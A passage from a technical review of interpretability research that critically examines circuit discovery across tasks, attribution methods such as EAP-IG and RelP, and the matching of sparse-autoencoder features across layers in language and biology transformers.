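| Secondary cause | Substantial effect, usually at least 10 points and three times random, but another group matters more | Pythia's S-inhibition heads on IOI |
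| Correlate | Expected attention pattern, but removal does little because the answer is already present by that layer | Pythia's name-movers on IOI |
| Interferer | Removal improves performance | Pythia's binding heads |
| Null | Effect about the same as for random heads | OLMoE's S-inhibition heads on IOI, judged by accuracy |

The categories are useful because researchers often report only whether they found a circuit. But the boundaries between categories are loose. For example, Xu lists OLMo's name-movers on IOI as a partial secondary cause, although their effect is only 1.8 times the random average and less than one standard deviation from it, which fits the definition of a null.

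The ratios can also be misleading, because they become huge when the random average is close to zero. OLMoE's name-movers have an effect 34 times the random average, and Pythia's S-inhibition heads only 7.4 times. But the two effects stand out from chance about equally well, since the first is about 3.4 standard deviations from the random average and the second about 3.9.

Components clearly interfered with the task only in variable binding. Xu selected the five Pythia heads that attended most to the correct city. Removing all five raised accuracy from 49% to 86.4%, and removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the city. When Xu excluded heads of this kind and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

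The same filter failed in OLMo, where 78% of heads attend mainly to the first token, compared with 54% in Pythia. All five of OLMo's selected heads were of this kind, but three helped with the task, one interfered with it and one had no effect. The five heads chosen with the filter had almost no effect. Xu concludes that researchers should also remove heads one at a time. This would reveal opposing effects within a group, but it would miss heads that can compensate for one another's removal, as the name-movers do in GPT-2 small.

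### When random heads do almost as much damage

Removing random heads is a poor control in the first layers, as OLMo's heads for continuing sequences showed. Pythia has a similar problem, since removing its heads for the same task lowered accuracy by 38 points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average. The random results ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. Later layers depend on how early heads process the input, so removing almost any early head can ruin the output.

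When the random effect is large, the comparison cannot detect a special role for the selected heads, even if they have one. A better test would remove the same heads and measure performance on other tasks. If OLMo's five heads in layer 0 specialise in sequences, removing them should damage IOI or variable binding much less than sequence tasks. Xu does not report this comparison.

The selected heads have different attention patterns across models. OLMo's and OLMoE's top-ranked heads for sequences give at least 95% of their attention to the current token, as expected from earlier work on "successor heads". Pythia's top head gives 91% to the previous token and 7% to the current one.

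### The hypothesis about mixture-of-experts models

OLMoE's previous-token heads had the largest effect on accuracy in three of the four tasks. Removing them lowered accuracy by 58 points on successor sequences, 38 on variable binding and 6 on greater-than. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, perhaps because sending each token through only a few experts makes a stable way of tracking position more important. IOI would be an exception because it depends directly on copying a name.

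The evidence for this is thin. On the greater-than task, removing eight previous-token heads lowered performance by 6.0 points and removing five task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6, so the difference could come from the number of heads removed. The task-specific heads also had a slightly larger effect on the logits. The evidence is therefore convincing on only two tasks, both in one model. Dense models can depend on previous-token heads too, as Pythia does on IOI and OLMo does on variable binding. Xu's comparison with ten random groups also leaves out the previous-token heads, the relevant ones here.

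However, the importance of previous-token heads can vary widely between tasks, even within one model. Removing them from Pythia lowered its score by 82 points on IOI, 28 on successor sequences and 6 on variable binding, but did not lower it on greater-than.

Xu acknowledges the small sample and makes predictions that could disprove the hypothesis. Other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX, should show the same dependence, and dense models trained on the same data should not. Each of the three models Xu tested also comes from a single training run. Since the six small models all used different heads, retraining one of the larger models might change which type matters most.

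### Scoring all the components at once

Xu tested a few known types of head. Li and Subramani instead scored every component, including the MLP blocks, using two automatic methods.

Both methods approximate activation patching, in which researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt $x$ and on a corrupted prompt $x'$ with a different answer. They then replace one component's activation in the ordinary run with its value from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, which is slow in a large model.

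Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all these effects together. A component's score is the change in its activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to that activation:

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's activation, $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the two prompts. The method averages the sensitivity over $m$ points on the straight line between the prompts, because the output barely responds at some points. Li and Subramani used five points.

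Relevance patching (RelP) uses the same kind of product but calculates sensitivity differently. It treats attention patterns and normalisation as constants, and when an MLP block multiplies two quantities, it divides the credit equally between them. It needs only one backward pass.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani studied addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours (CopyColors), and the easy and hard versions of a science exam (ARC). They used two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contained every component found in at least half of the examples' circuits. They then defined three measures.

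Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Necessity compares the damage from removing the task's circuit with the damage from removing random components, as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random components} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

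If normal accuracy is 80%, and it falls to 60% without the random components and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses without one of the other five tasks' circuits. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without another task's circuit, the gap is only 2 points.

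Li and Subramani made these measurements for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again for individual neurons inside the MLP blocks:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

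The same components recur in almost every example of a task, but they matter about as much to other tasks. The neurons are much more specific to one task but seldom recur across its examples. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results. Even the gap of 5.4 points comes entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was over 13 points, while in the other three models it was about zero.

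### How much of this follows from the choice of units

Circuits of whole components may overlap partly because MLP blocks are so large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% of components ranked by EAP-IG, about 23, are almost all MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, so the circuits for different tasks are almost bound to be similar. In one Gemma model, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical.

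Removing most of a model's MLP blocks will probably make it fail at every task, whichever task was used to choose the blocks. The specificity gap would then be near zero even if the model used the blocks differently for each task.

This cannot explain the whole result. EAP-IG circuits in the Llama and Qwen models contain many more attention heads and overlap less, but their specificity gaps are still close to zero. Li and Subramani also compared tasks in pairs, keeping only components found in every example's circuit. They removed the components both tasks shared and, separately, those only one task used. For five of the six tasks, removing the components exclusive to a task harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while other tasks lost 25% on average.

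The random control for necessity also has too few MLP blocks. It is supposed to contain as many heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, all from outside the circuit. But under EAP-IG, circuits of this size contain more than half of the model's MLP blocks for every model and task, and the average circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28. A control of the same size must therefore contain more heads instead. Removing a whole MLP block probably does more damage than removing one head, so the necessity of 0.56 may well be too high. Li and Subramani also did not match the control to the circuit by layer, which Xu did.

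Low reuse of neurons across examples may not mean that a model solves each example differently. An experiment with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests another explanation. These features behaved much like neurons, with low reuse and high specificity. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI examples, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed each example's own top features instead, the correct name became far less likely. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example.

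### Circuits that change with the method and the wording

Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The method therefore changed the circuit more than the task did, so a component that recurs under one method might do so because of how that method assigns scores.

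*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability of such circuits to three sources. A connection's importance varies between inputs even when researchers calculate it exactly, the sample of inputs is limited, and a small difference in score can decide whether a connection passes the cut-off for inclusion. These problems are not specific to EAP-IG. Counting every connection equally may also make circuits seem less stable than they are, if a few connections produce most of the effect and only the less important ones change.

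The formula can be improved, however. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average sensitivity, as if the activation changed evenly between the two prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the sensitivity at each step by the change that occurs during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

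Here $M$ measures the model's preference for the right answer, and $x^k$ and $a^k$ are the input and the activation at step $k$. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first of five steps, and the sensitivity is 2 at the start of that step and 0 afterwards. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.4, while the revised formula gives 2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with new prompt samples, the revised method found circuits that were at least as consistent as those from EAP-IG, and often more so.

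The circuit found for a task can change when the prompts are reworded. Wu and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on a grammar task, choosing the right verb form for a subject, and identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 sentences. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also differed between templates in other tasks and in another small model.

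High reuse on prompts in one format may therefore be weak evidence about how the model does the same task in another format. The format hardly varies in Li and Subramani's tasks; addition problems, for example, all take the form "Compute: 47 + 63 =". But rewording a prompt does not always produce a new circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Nainani and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small reused the IOI circuit on altered prompts and added some connections.

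### General-purpose parts or units that are too coarse

Li and Subramani offer two main explanations for why all tasks share some components. The components may be general-purpose mechanisms that work the same way in many tasks, such as one that retrieves an item from earlier in the text. Or they may be too coarse a unit of analysis. A single MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains over 9,000 neurons, so two tasks can depend on the same block while using different parts of it.

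In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head, 4.10, attends mostly to the start-of-text marker. Head 15.18 is a better candidate for a general-purpose component, though the only evidence is its attention pattern. From the last position, it gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI.

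For the MLP blocks, the neuron results support the second explanation. Most pairs of tasks share almost no neurons, with overlaps of at most 0.19. The two versions of the science exam overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, so the measure can detect similar tasks. The result is not conclusive, because many of the selected neurons may respond to a prompt's format or topic, and two tasks could share an operation but still differ in those neurons.

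Merullo and colleagues' evidence for reuse is compatible with this because they compared only attention heads, while Li and Subramani's shared components are mostly MLP blocks. Some heads may perform the same function across tasks even if the shared MLP blocks do different things for different tasks.

Another way to test for shared function is to keep one task's circuit and see whether it can do another task. Researchers run the model on an ordinary prompt from task A but replace everything outside task B's circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. The score, called cross-task faithfulness, is

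$$F(A,B) = \frac{m^{A \leftarrow B} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ measures performance on task A, $m^{A \leftarrow B}$ is the result with only B's circuit intact, and the other terms come from the unmodified model on the two prompts. A score of 1 means that B's circuit performs task A as well as the whole model does.

This test and simple overlap can give different results. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten tasks in five models, with five tasks on the form of language, such as grammar, and five on reasoning and knowledge. Circuits for the language tasks did not overlap especially strongly with one another, but they performed one another's tasks better than the reasoning and knowledge tasks. Sharing a few important connections may be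 enough for two circuits to do similar work, even if most of their other connections differ.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) used the same test with closer control over the wording and found that arithmetic and grammar circuits were largely separate. Circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were similar and behaved alike across tasks, but the circuits for calculating an expression differed from those for spelling out the same expression. Circuits for choosing which part of a sum to calculate first could not identify the structure of a sentence, and vice versa.

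Circuit size affected these results too. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit made of the top 2.5% of connections for spelling out expressions could also do arithmetic reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues suspect it included unnecessary connections. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks when the researchers kept only the smallest set of connections that recovered 85% of performance on the original task. An oversized circuit can therefore make reuse look more common than it is.

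Li and Subramani found that addition shared most of its important components with unrelated tasks, while Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic was largely separate from grammar. The studies used different tasks, and Li and Subramani compared components while Kisako and colleagues compared the connections between components. A model can use the same MLP blocks for two tasks but send different signals between them. Different connections alone do not settle the question, because general-purpose components could also be connected differently for each task.

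A more decisive experiment would split a shared component into smaller parts, such as neurons or the one-dimensional channels between heads. If removing some parts harms only addition and removing others harms only IOI, the component is too coarse a unit. If the same parts matter to both tasks, researchers could then change the activity of those parts and check whether later components respond the same way in each task. Merullo and colleagues' experiment with Colored Objects is close to this second test, so it remains the best evidence here for a general-purpose mechanism.

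Such an experiment would also need tasks that share an answer format but require different operations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* found that heads selected on a symbolic task also had some effect on a version in ordinary language. Both versions ended in a yes-or-no answer, so the heads could have been combining evidence in both or just helping to produce the "yes" or "no". The multiple-choice tasks in Li and Subramani's study have the same ambiguity. Under RelP, the circuits for CopyColors and the science exams overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, although naming a colour from a passage and answering a science question share little besides the choice of a letter.

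## Features followed from layer to layer

Splitting components into features gives researchers finer parts to compare, but they must then work out which features in different layers belong together. They usually train a separate SAE on each layer, and the order of the features in each SAE is arbitrary, so feature 14548 in layer 24 is no more likely to correspond to feature 14548 in layer 23 than to any other feature in that layer. Both layers may have a feature for particle physics, but to match the two, researchers need a rule for what counts as the same feature.

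### Three ways to link features

One rule compares decoder directions. A feature that passes through a layer unchanged should have nearly the same direction in both SAEs. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, describe an earlier one-to-one version, which minimises the total squared distance between paired directions:

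$$\min_{P}\ \lVert W^{(B)} - W^{(A)}P \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $W^{(A)}$ and $W^{(B)}$ are the decoder directions of the two SAEs, and $P$ reorders the columns of the first.

One-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner, even a feature that the layer has just created. It also fails when one SAE divides a concept more finely than the other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 4,096 features, a single feature responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. An SAE with 131,072 features has a separate feature for each. If this happened between two layers, one-to-one pairing would link the broad feature to one of the narrow ones, and the other narrow features would look new even though the model had created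 nothing.

Laptev and colleagues matched each feature to its closest counterpart, even if several features shared the same one. They compared this rule with one-to-one pairing by using each set of matches to predict activations after layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B from features after layer 14. The closest matches explained more of the variance.

Another approach compares when features are active. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, records both features at every token, and calculates their correlation or their pointwise mutual information:

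$$PMI(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Here $P(i)$ and $P(j)$ are the shares of tokens at which each feature is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share at which both are. A PMI of 3 means the two are active together eight times as often as they would be if they were independent. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used this measure on Geneformer, a transformer that is trained on gene activity in single cells and whose tokens stand for genes.

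Matching features by activity can link those with quite different directions, which helps if a layer reads a concept along one direction and rewrites it along another. But it needs far more data than comparing weights, and it doesn't show whether one feature influences another or both have a shared cause. A feature in layer 2 and a feature in layer 20 that both respond to the word "Paris" will be active together even if neither affects the other.

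Researchers can also avoid matching altogether by training one dictionary of features on several layers. A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, reads the activations of all the chosen layers and computes a single list of coefficients. It then rebuilds each layer with its own set of directions:

$$\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}^{(\ell)}$$

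The coefficient $z_j$ has no layer index, so feature *j* is the same feature in every layer by definition. Its direction can change with depth, and the length of $\mathbf{d}_j^{(\ell)}$ shows how strongly it is present in layer $\ell$.

Cross-layer transcoders also avoid matching, because each feature has a separate output direction for every MLP block it contributes to. The transcoder in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* has 49,152 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The number of output directions per feature falls from 12 in the first layer to one in the last, and together these directions contain about 2.9 billion numbers. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, so the transcoder's size is one good reason to keep matching features between separate SAEs.

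A shared dictionary also assumes much of what a study of recurrence is meant to test. A feature with an output direction in each of ten layers need not have the same effect in all ten. Goodfire, an interpretability company, took one feature from layer 8 on the greater-than task and added up its output directions over all later layers. The sum favoured end years above about 60 whatever the start year, so it could promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. The sum does not show whether the directions in the individual layers have similar effects.

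### Tracing a feature back through one layer

Laptev and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it with 16,384 features each. They start with a feature in the residual stream after a layer and look for its closest match in three places: the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. The score for each place *P* is the highest cosine similarity between the feature's direction $\mathbf{f}$ and any direction in that SAE:

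$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\ \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{d}_k^{(P)}$$

They then read the feature's origin from the scores:

| Score in the previous residual stream | Score in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over unchanged |
| High | High | Already present, then processed by the layer |
| Low | High | Newly created by the layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

The boundary between high and low differs from layer to layer. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs describe 2,048-dimensional vectors, taken before the model maps them into the 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Their directions can't be compared with those of the stream, so Laptev and colleagues trained their own attention SAEs.

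To check the scores against real activity, they took 1,000 texts from four collections (web pages, short stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five tokens from each. They grouped every active feature by which of its three matches were active on the same token. The scores differed between the groups largely as expected. For example, features with only the MLP match active tended to have high MLP scores and low residual scores.

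However, the largest group consisted of features with no active match. Laptev and colleagues suggest that sporadic activations or matching errors could explain this. Many features also changed groups between tokens. A feature whose only active match on one token was in attention had a 45% chance of having active matches in both attention and the previous stream elsewhere. "Newly created" is therefore better treated as describing one occurrence of a feature than as a fixed property of that feature.

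The model has three ranges of depth, which differ in the mix of feature origins. In layers 0–5, many features have no active match and the proportions change quickly. The proportions are fairly stable in layers 6–15. In layers 16–25, the model carries over more and more features, and after layer 18 fewer come from the MLP block alone. Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar division, into layers 0–8, 9–16 and 17–31.

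Attention accounts for many more features in Llama than in Gemma. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their attention SAEs for Gemma were not good enough, so the scarcity of attention features in Gemma may be weak evidence about the model itself.

### Chaining the matches into a flow graph

Repeating this search layer by layer produces a flow graph. One graph starts from feature 14548 in layer 24, which responds to particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. In layers 1–6, its predecessors concern experiments and abstract particle physics. In layer 7, the closest MLP feature, about datasets and measurements, scores 0.82, while the closest feature in the previous residual stream, about dark matter, scores only 0.30. In layer 17, an MLP feature about gauge theories scores 0.79, and the closest residual feature scores 0.48. From layer 17 on, the features become more theoretical.

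Laptev and colleagues classify the features in layers 7 and 17 as processed rather than new. But for one of their steering experiments, they cut the graphs wherever the residual score fell below 0.5. That rule would split the particle-physics graph at both layers into three separate chains, so whether the concept persists from layer 1 to layer 24 depends on the cut-off.

The two ends of a chain can differ even when every link is strong. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and four such steps can add up to more than 90 degrees, enough to make a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. Matching the first layer directly with the last would reveal this, but Laptev and colleagues avoid long-range matching because features change so much along the way. They use the features' labels to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same.

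A flow graph can still offer a clue to odd behaviour. Researchers had previously found that strongly amplifying a layer 12 feature for London made Gemma write about fashion and design. The flow graph for this feature contains fashion-related features in earlier layers, which may explain the side effect. However, Laptev and colleagues already knew to look for a link to fashion when they built the graph.

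### Deactivation and steering

If a match is a real predecessor, removing it should switch off the later feature. Laptev and colleagues tested this by changing the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at a single token:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + (r-1)\,a\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $a$ is the predecessor's activation and $\mathbf{d}$ is its direction. Setting $r$ to 0 removes the predecessor, and values above 1 amplify it. The experiment covered 13,106 active features from 35 web texts, with five tokens per text and up to 25 features per token in each of layers 6, 12 and 18.

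Removing the closest match switched off the later feature much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. If a feature had several active predecessors, switching it off usually required removing all of them. In many cases, a feature with no remaining match was about as likely to stay active as to switch off, so the method misses some causes.

For matches in the residual stream, success is weaker evidence than it seems, because the way the researchers chose the matches already makes success likely. An SAE feature typically responds to vectors that point roughly in its decoder direction, so subtracting a vector with a cosine of 0.9 to that direction will remove most of what the feature detects. A better control would subtract a vector that is random except for having the same length and the same cosine to the later feature. If this worked equally well, the test would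 confirm only that the two directions are similar.

In steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues tested whether flow graphs help control what Gemma writes. To suppress the topic of physics, they chose ten features from layers 3–24 and used flow graphs to find related ones. Gemma then continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", and GPT-4o mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of physics. Suppressing the related features in several layers worked better than suppressing only the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention.

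When the aim was instead to introduce a topic such as weddings or religion, acting on several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a small trial without careful tuning, features in layer 5 worked best for introducing the topic of research methods. All ten starting features for that topic came from layers 12–25, so the flow graph added useful features that the original selection lacked. But the baseline for suppressing physics used fewer features than the method being tested. A fairer baseline would use the same number of physics features, chosen by their labels without a flow graph.

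### How similar unrelated features can be

Any feature has a closest match, so a match means something only if it is closer than chance would make it. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The best of *n* random directions in *d* dimensions does better, with a cosine of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For 16,384 directions, the formula gives 0.09, slightly above the true average of about 0.08. By this standard, the residual score of 0.30 in layer 7 is far above chance, and so is 0.15, the minimum Laptev and colleagues required to keep an MLP or attention feature in a steering graph.

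SAEs, however, learn directions that help to rebuild activations, which vary much more along some directions than others, so features can be closer together than random directions would be. If 16,384 random directions all lay within the same 200 dimensions, the best match would have an average cosine of about 0.28. Kendiukhov found some crowding within each layer of Geneformer, where the average absolute cosine between features was 0.033–0.040, compared with about 0.024 for random directions in the same space.

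A stricter comparison would be to train SAEs on artificial activations that vary along the same directions as the real ones, then count the matches between their features. Another would be to count matches between two neighbouring layers of a transformer with random weights, since some directions will persist in its residual stream without any training. Laptev and colleagues report neither baseline.

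### Two studies that disagree

Two 2026 studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether features persist from layer to layer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They also measured how many features of any kind have a match in the next layer, and Kendiukhov did the same for Geneformer.

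| | Cho and colleagues | Kendiukhov |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B | Geneformer |
| Minimum cosine for a match | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Layer 0 features with a match in layer 1 | 13% and 17% | 2.5% |
| Features with a match between later neighbouring layers | Mostly 60–70% in GPT-2, over 95% in Gemma | 2–3% |
| Most persistent features | Mostly single names | Mostly without a known biological meaning |

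Cho and colleagues also compared the automatically generated descriptions of matched features in GPT-2 small. Pairs with very high persistence had an average similarity of 0.682, against 0.157 for pairs with low persistence. In Gemma 2 2B the figures were 0.61 and 0.32. The highly persistent pairs were overwhelmingly features for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott".

This is reasonable evidence that a feature for a name remains a feature for that name. The evidence is weaker for other features, partly because the measure depends on how the features are described. Two descriptions of a "Cruz" feature will probably both contain "Cruz", while two descriptions of a more abstract feature can use different words for the same thing.

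The definition of high persistence is also unclear. Cho and colleagues used a Z-score above 50, which they say compares features with random pairs of vectors. But in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, even two identical directions would be only about 28 standard deviations above the average random pair. They must have used a narrower distribution, perhaps of best matches or averages.

In Geneformer, features that persisted through more layers were less likely to match known biology. Of the features in layer 0, 98.2% lasted for at most three layers, and 59.6% of these matched a known gene set or pathway, compared with only 3.7% of the longer-lasting ones. No feature from layer 0 had a matching feature in layer 12 or beyond.

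Matching the same model's features by activity gave a very different result. Between 97.4% and 99.8% of features had a PMI above 3 with at least one feature five or six layers later. Kendiukhov concludes that the model passes information between distinct sets of features. That may be right, but features in different layers that respond to the same gene will also be active together, which could explain much of the result.

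### How far the SAEs explain the gap

Architecture alone is not a convincing explanation, because Geneformer is a transformer with a residual stream, like GPT-2 and Gemma, so its layers should not have to erase existing directions. Its inputs are very different from theirs, and it may transform them more thoroughly, but neither study tests this.

The cut-off surely matters, since Cho and colleagues count a pair with a cosine of 0.5 as persistent, while Kendiukhov counts it as unrelated. The starting layer matters too. Kendiukhov's detailed counts all begin at layer 0, where the language models also show a sharp break, but that cannot explain the 2–3% reported for later layers.

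SAE training may account for much of the rest. Kendiukhov trained each SAE with five passes over one million token positions. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) showed that individual features can be unreliable when an SAE is trained on little data. They trained SAEs on a single layer of Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of text and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the 500-million-token SAE, with cosines above 0.7.

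With 5 million tokens, two SAEs of one type shared only 2.2% of their features. The figure rose to 16.9% with 25 million tokens and 28.9% with 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28.4% with 5 million tokens to 47.3% with 50 million. The 2.2% figure is as low as Kendiukhov's, even though both SAEs describe the same layer and there is no change between layers to detect. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Ghosh and colleagues also required the encoders to agree and used larger SAEs.

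Even 28.9% may be optimistic for SAEs trained on different layers. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the matched features have the same number in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely by chance, and it suggests that both SAEs started from the same random weights, an advantage that SAEs for different layers may not have.

Other evidence comes from SAEs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. With a close match again requiring both cosines to be above 0.7, the share of features with a close match under another seed was 20% in a middle layer of DINOv2, 52% in a late layer of SigLIP, and 79% in a late layer of DINOv2 with a smaller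 SAE.

These figures set a rough ceiling for any comparison between layers. If only 20% of features reappear when a researcher retrains the SAE on the same layer, finding 18% in the next layer would mean that nearly all the reproducible features had persisted. With a ceiling of 79%, the same result would mean that most of them had changed. Kendiukhov could measure the ceiling for Geneformer by training a second SAE on one layer with a new seed.

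Some evidence points to stability. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models and found that about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had matches, at a cosine of 0.7, in every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. More common features were more likely to recur, as their theory predicts. In that theory, a small SAE learns the most common of the model's underlying features and a larger one adds rarer ones.

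Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that seed-dependent features contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. A layer could therefore preserve a group of related directions while separate SAEs divide that group differently. Counting matches between individual features would then underestimate how much persists.

The 2–3% probably reflects the SAEs and the strict cut-off at least as much as Geneformer itself. The high figures for language models are also hard to trust, because a cosine similarity of 0.3 may not be much higher than that between unrelated features in the same part of the space.

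### Whether matched features have the same effect

Li also tested whether matched features have the same effect on the model's output. He removed a feature, separately removed its match under another seed, and compared the resulting changes. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

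Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient. In the middle layer of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 close matches failed. Two features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image, and a formula for the difference at the layer itself separates these factors:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all image tokens, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. If two features point in the same direction and are equally strong, but $\rho$ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, which is above Li's limit of 0.25. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even when the activations match perfectly, so the usual "strict" cut-off of 0.7 still lets through pairs that make quite different contributions. Setting a limit on the error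 from this formula predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99% of pairs, without running the later layers.

Similar features in different layers can also differ in effect because an earlier feature has more of the network ahead of it. Cho and colleagues removed single-token features throughout Gemma 2 2B. This lowered the logit of the feature's own token by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early removals disrupted the layers that followed about seven times as much as late ones. These features were of the same type rather than matched pairs, but the results suggest that a feature for "Cruz" could keep its direction and meaning while its role changes with depth.

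The choice of SAE also affects the result. In Gemma 3 1B, Cho and colleagues removed a token's feature and then read a prediction directly from the same layer. The token kept roughly the same rank for 91% of features from Gemma Scope and 68% of those from another collection of SAEs.

A direct test of persistence would apply Li's comparison to neighbouring layers by removing a feature from one layer and its match from the next. Li cites a similar study, in which Cao and colleagues match features across the layers of a language model and check each match by replacing one feature with the other.

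## Blocks of layers that repeat the same computation

Two layers can pass the same feature along while changing the rest of the residual stream in quite different ways. To look for layers that repeat a whole computation, researchers usually start with a layer-by-layer similarity matrix. They run many inputs through a model, compare each token's vector after layer *l* with the same token's vector after layer *m*, and enter the average cosine similarity in row *l* and column *m*. In many trained transformers, the matrix has bright squares along its diagonal, where several neighbouring layers have similar outputs. Similar outputs alone do not show that these layers apply the same operation.

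But neighbouring layers look alike whatever they compute, because each one only adds to what is already in the stream. Suppose a layer adds an update that is perpendicular to the stream and 0.3 times as long. The cosine similarity between the stream before and after is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

The next layer could do something unrelated and produce the same result. After five such layers, each adding an update perpendicular to everything before it, the similarity between the stream at the start and at the end is still 0.81. A few very large values in the stream can push this similarity higher.

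Comparing the updates themselves would remove this effect, but the same operation can produce different updates when its input stream has changed. Researchers therefore have to test which operation each layer performs.

### The block-recurrent hypothesis

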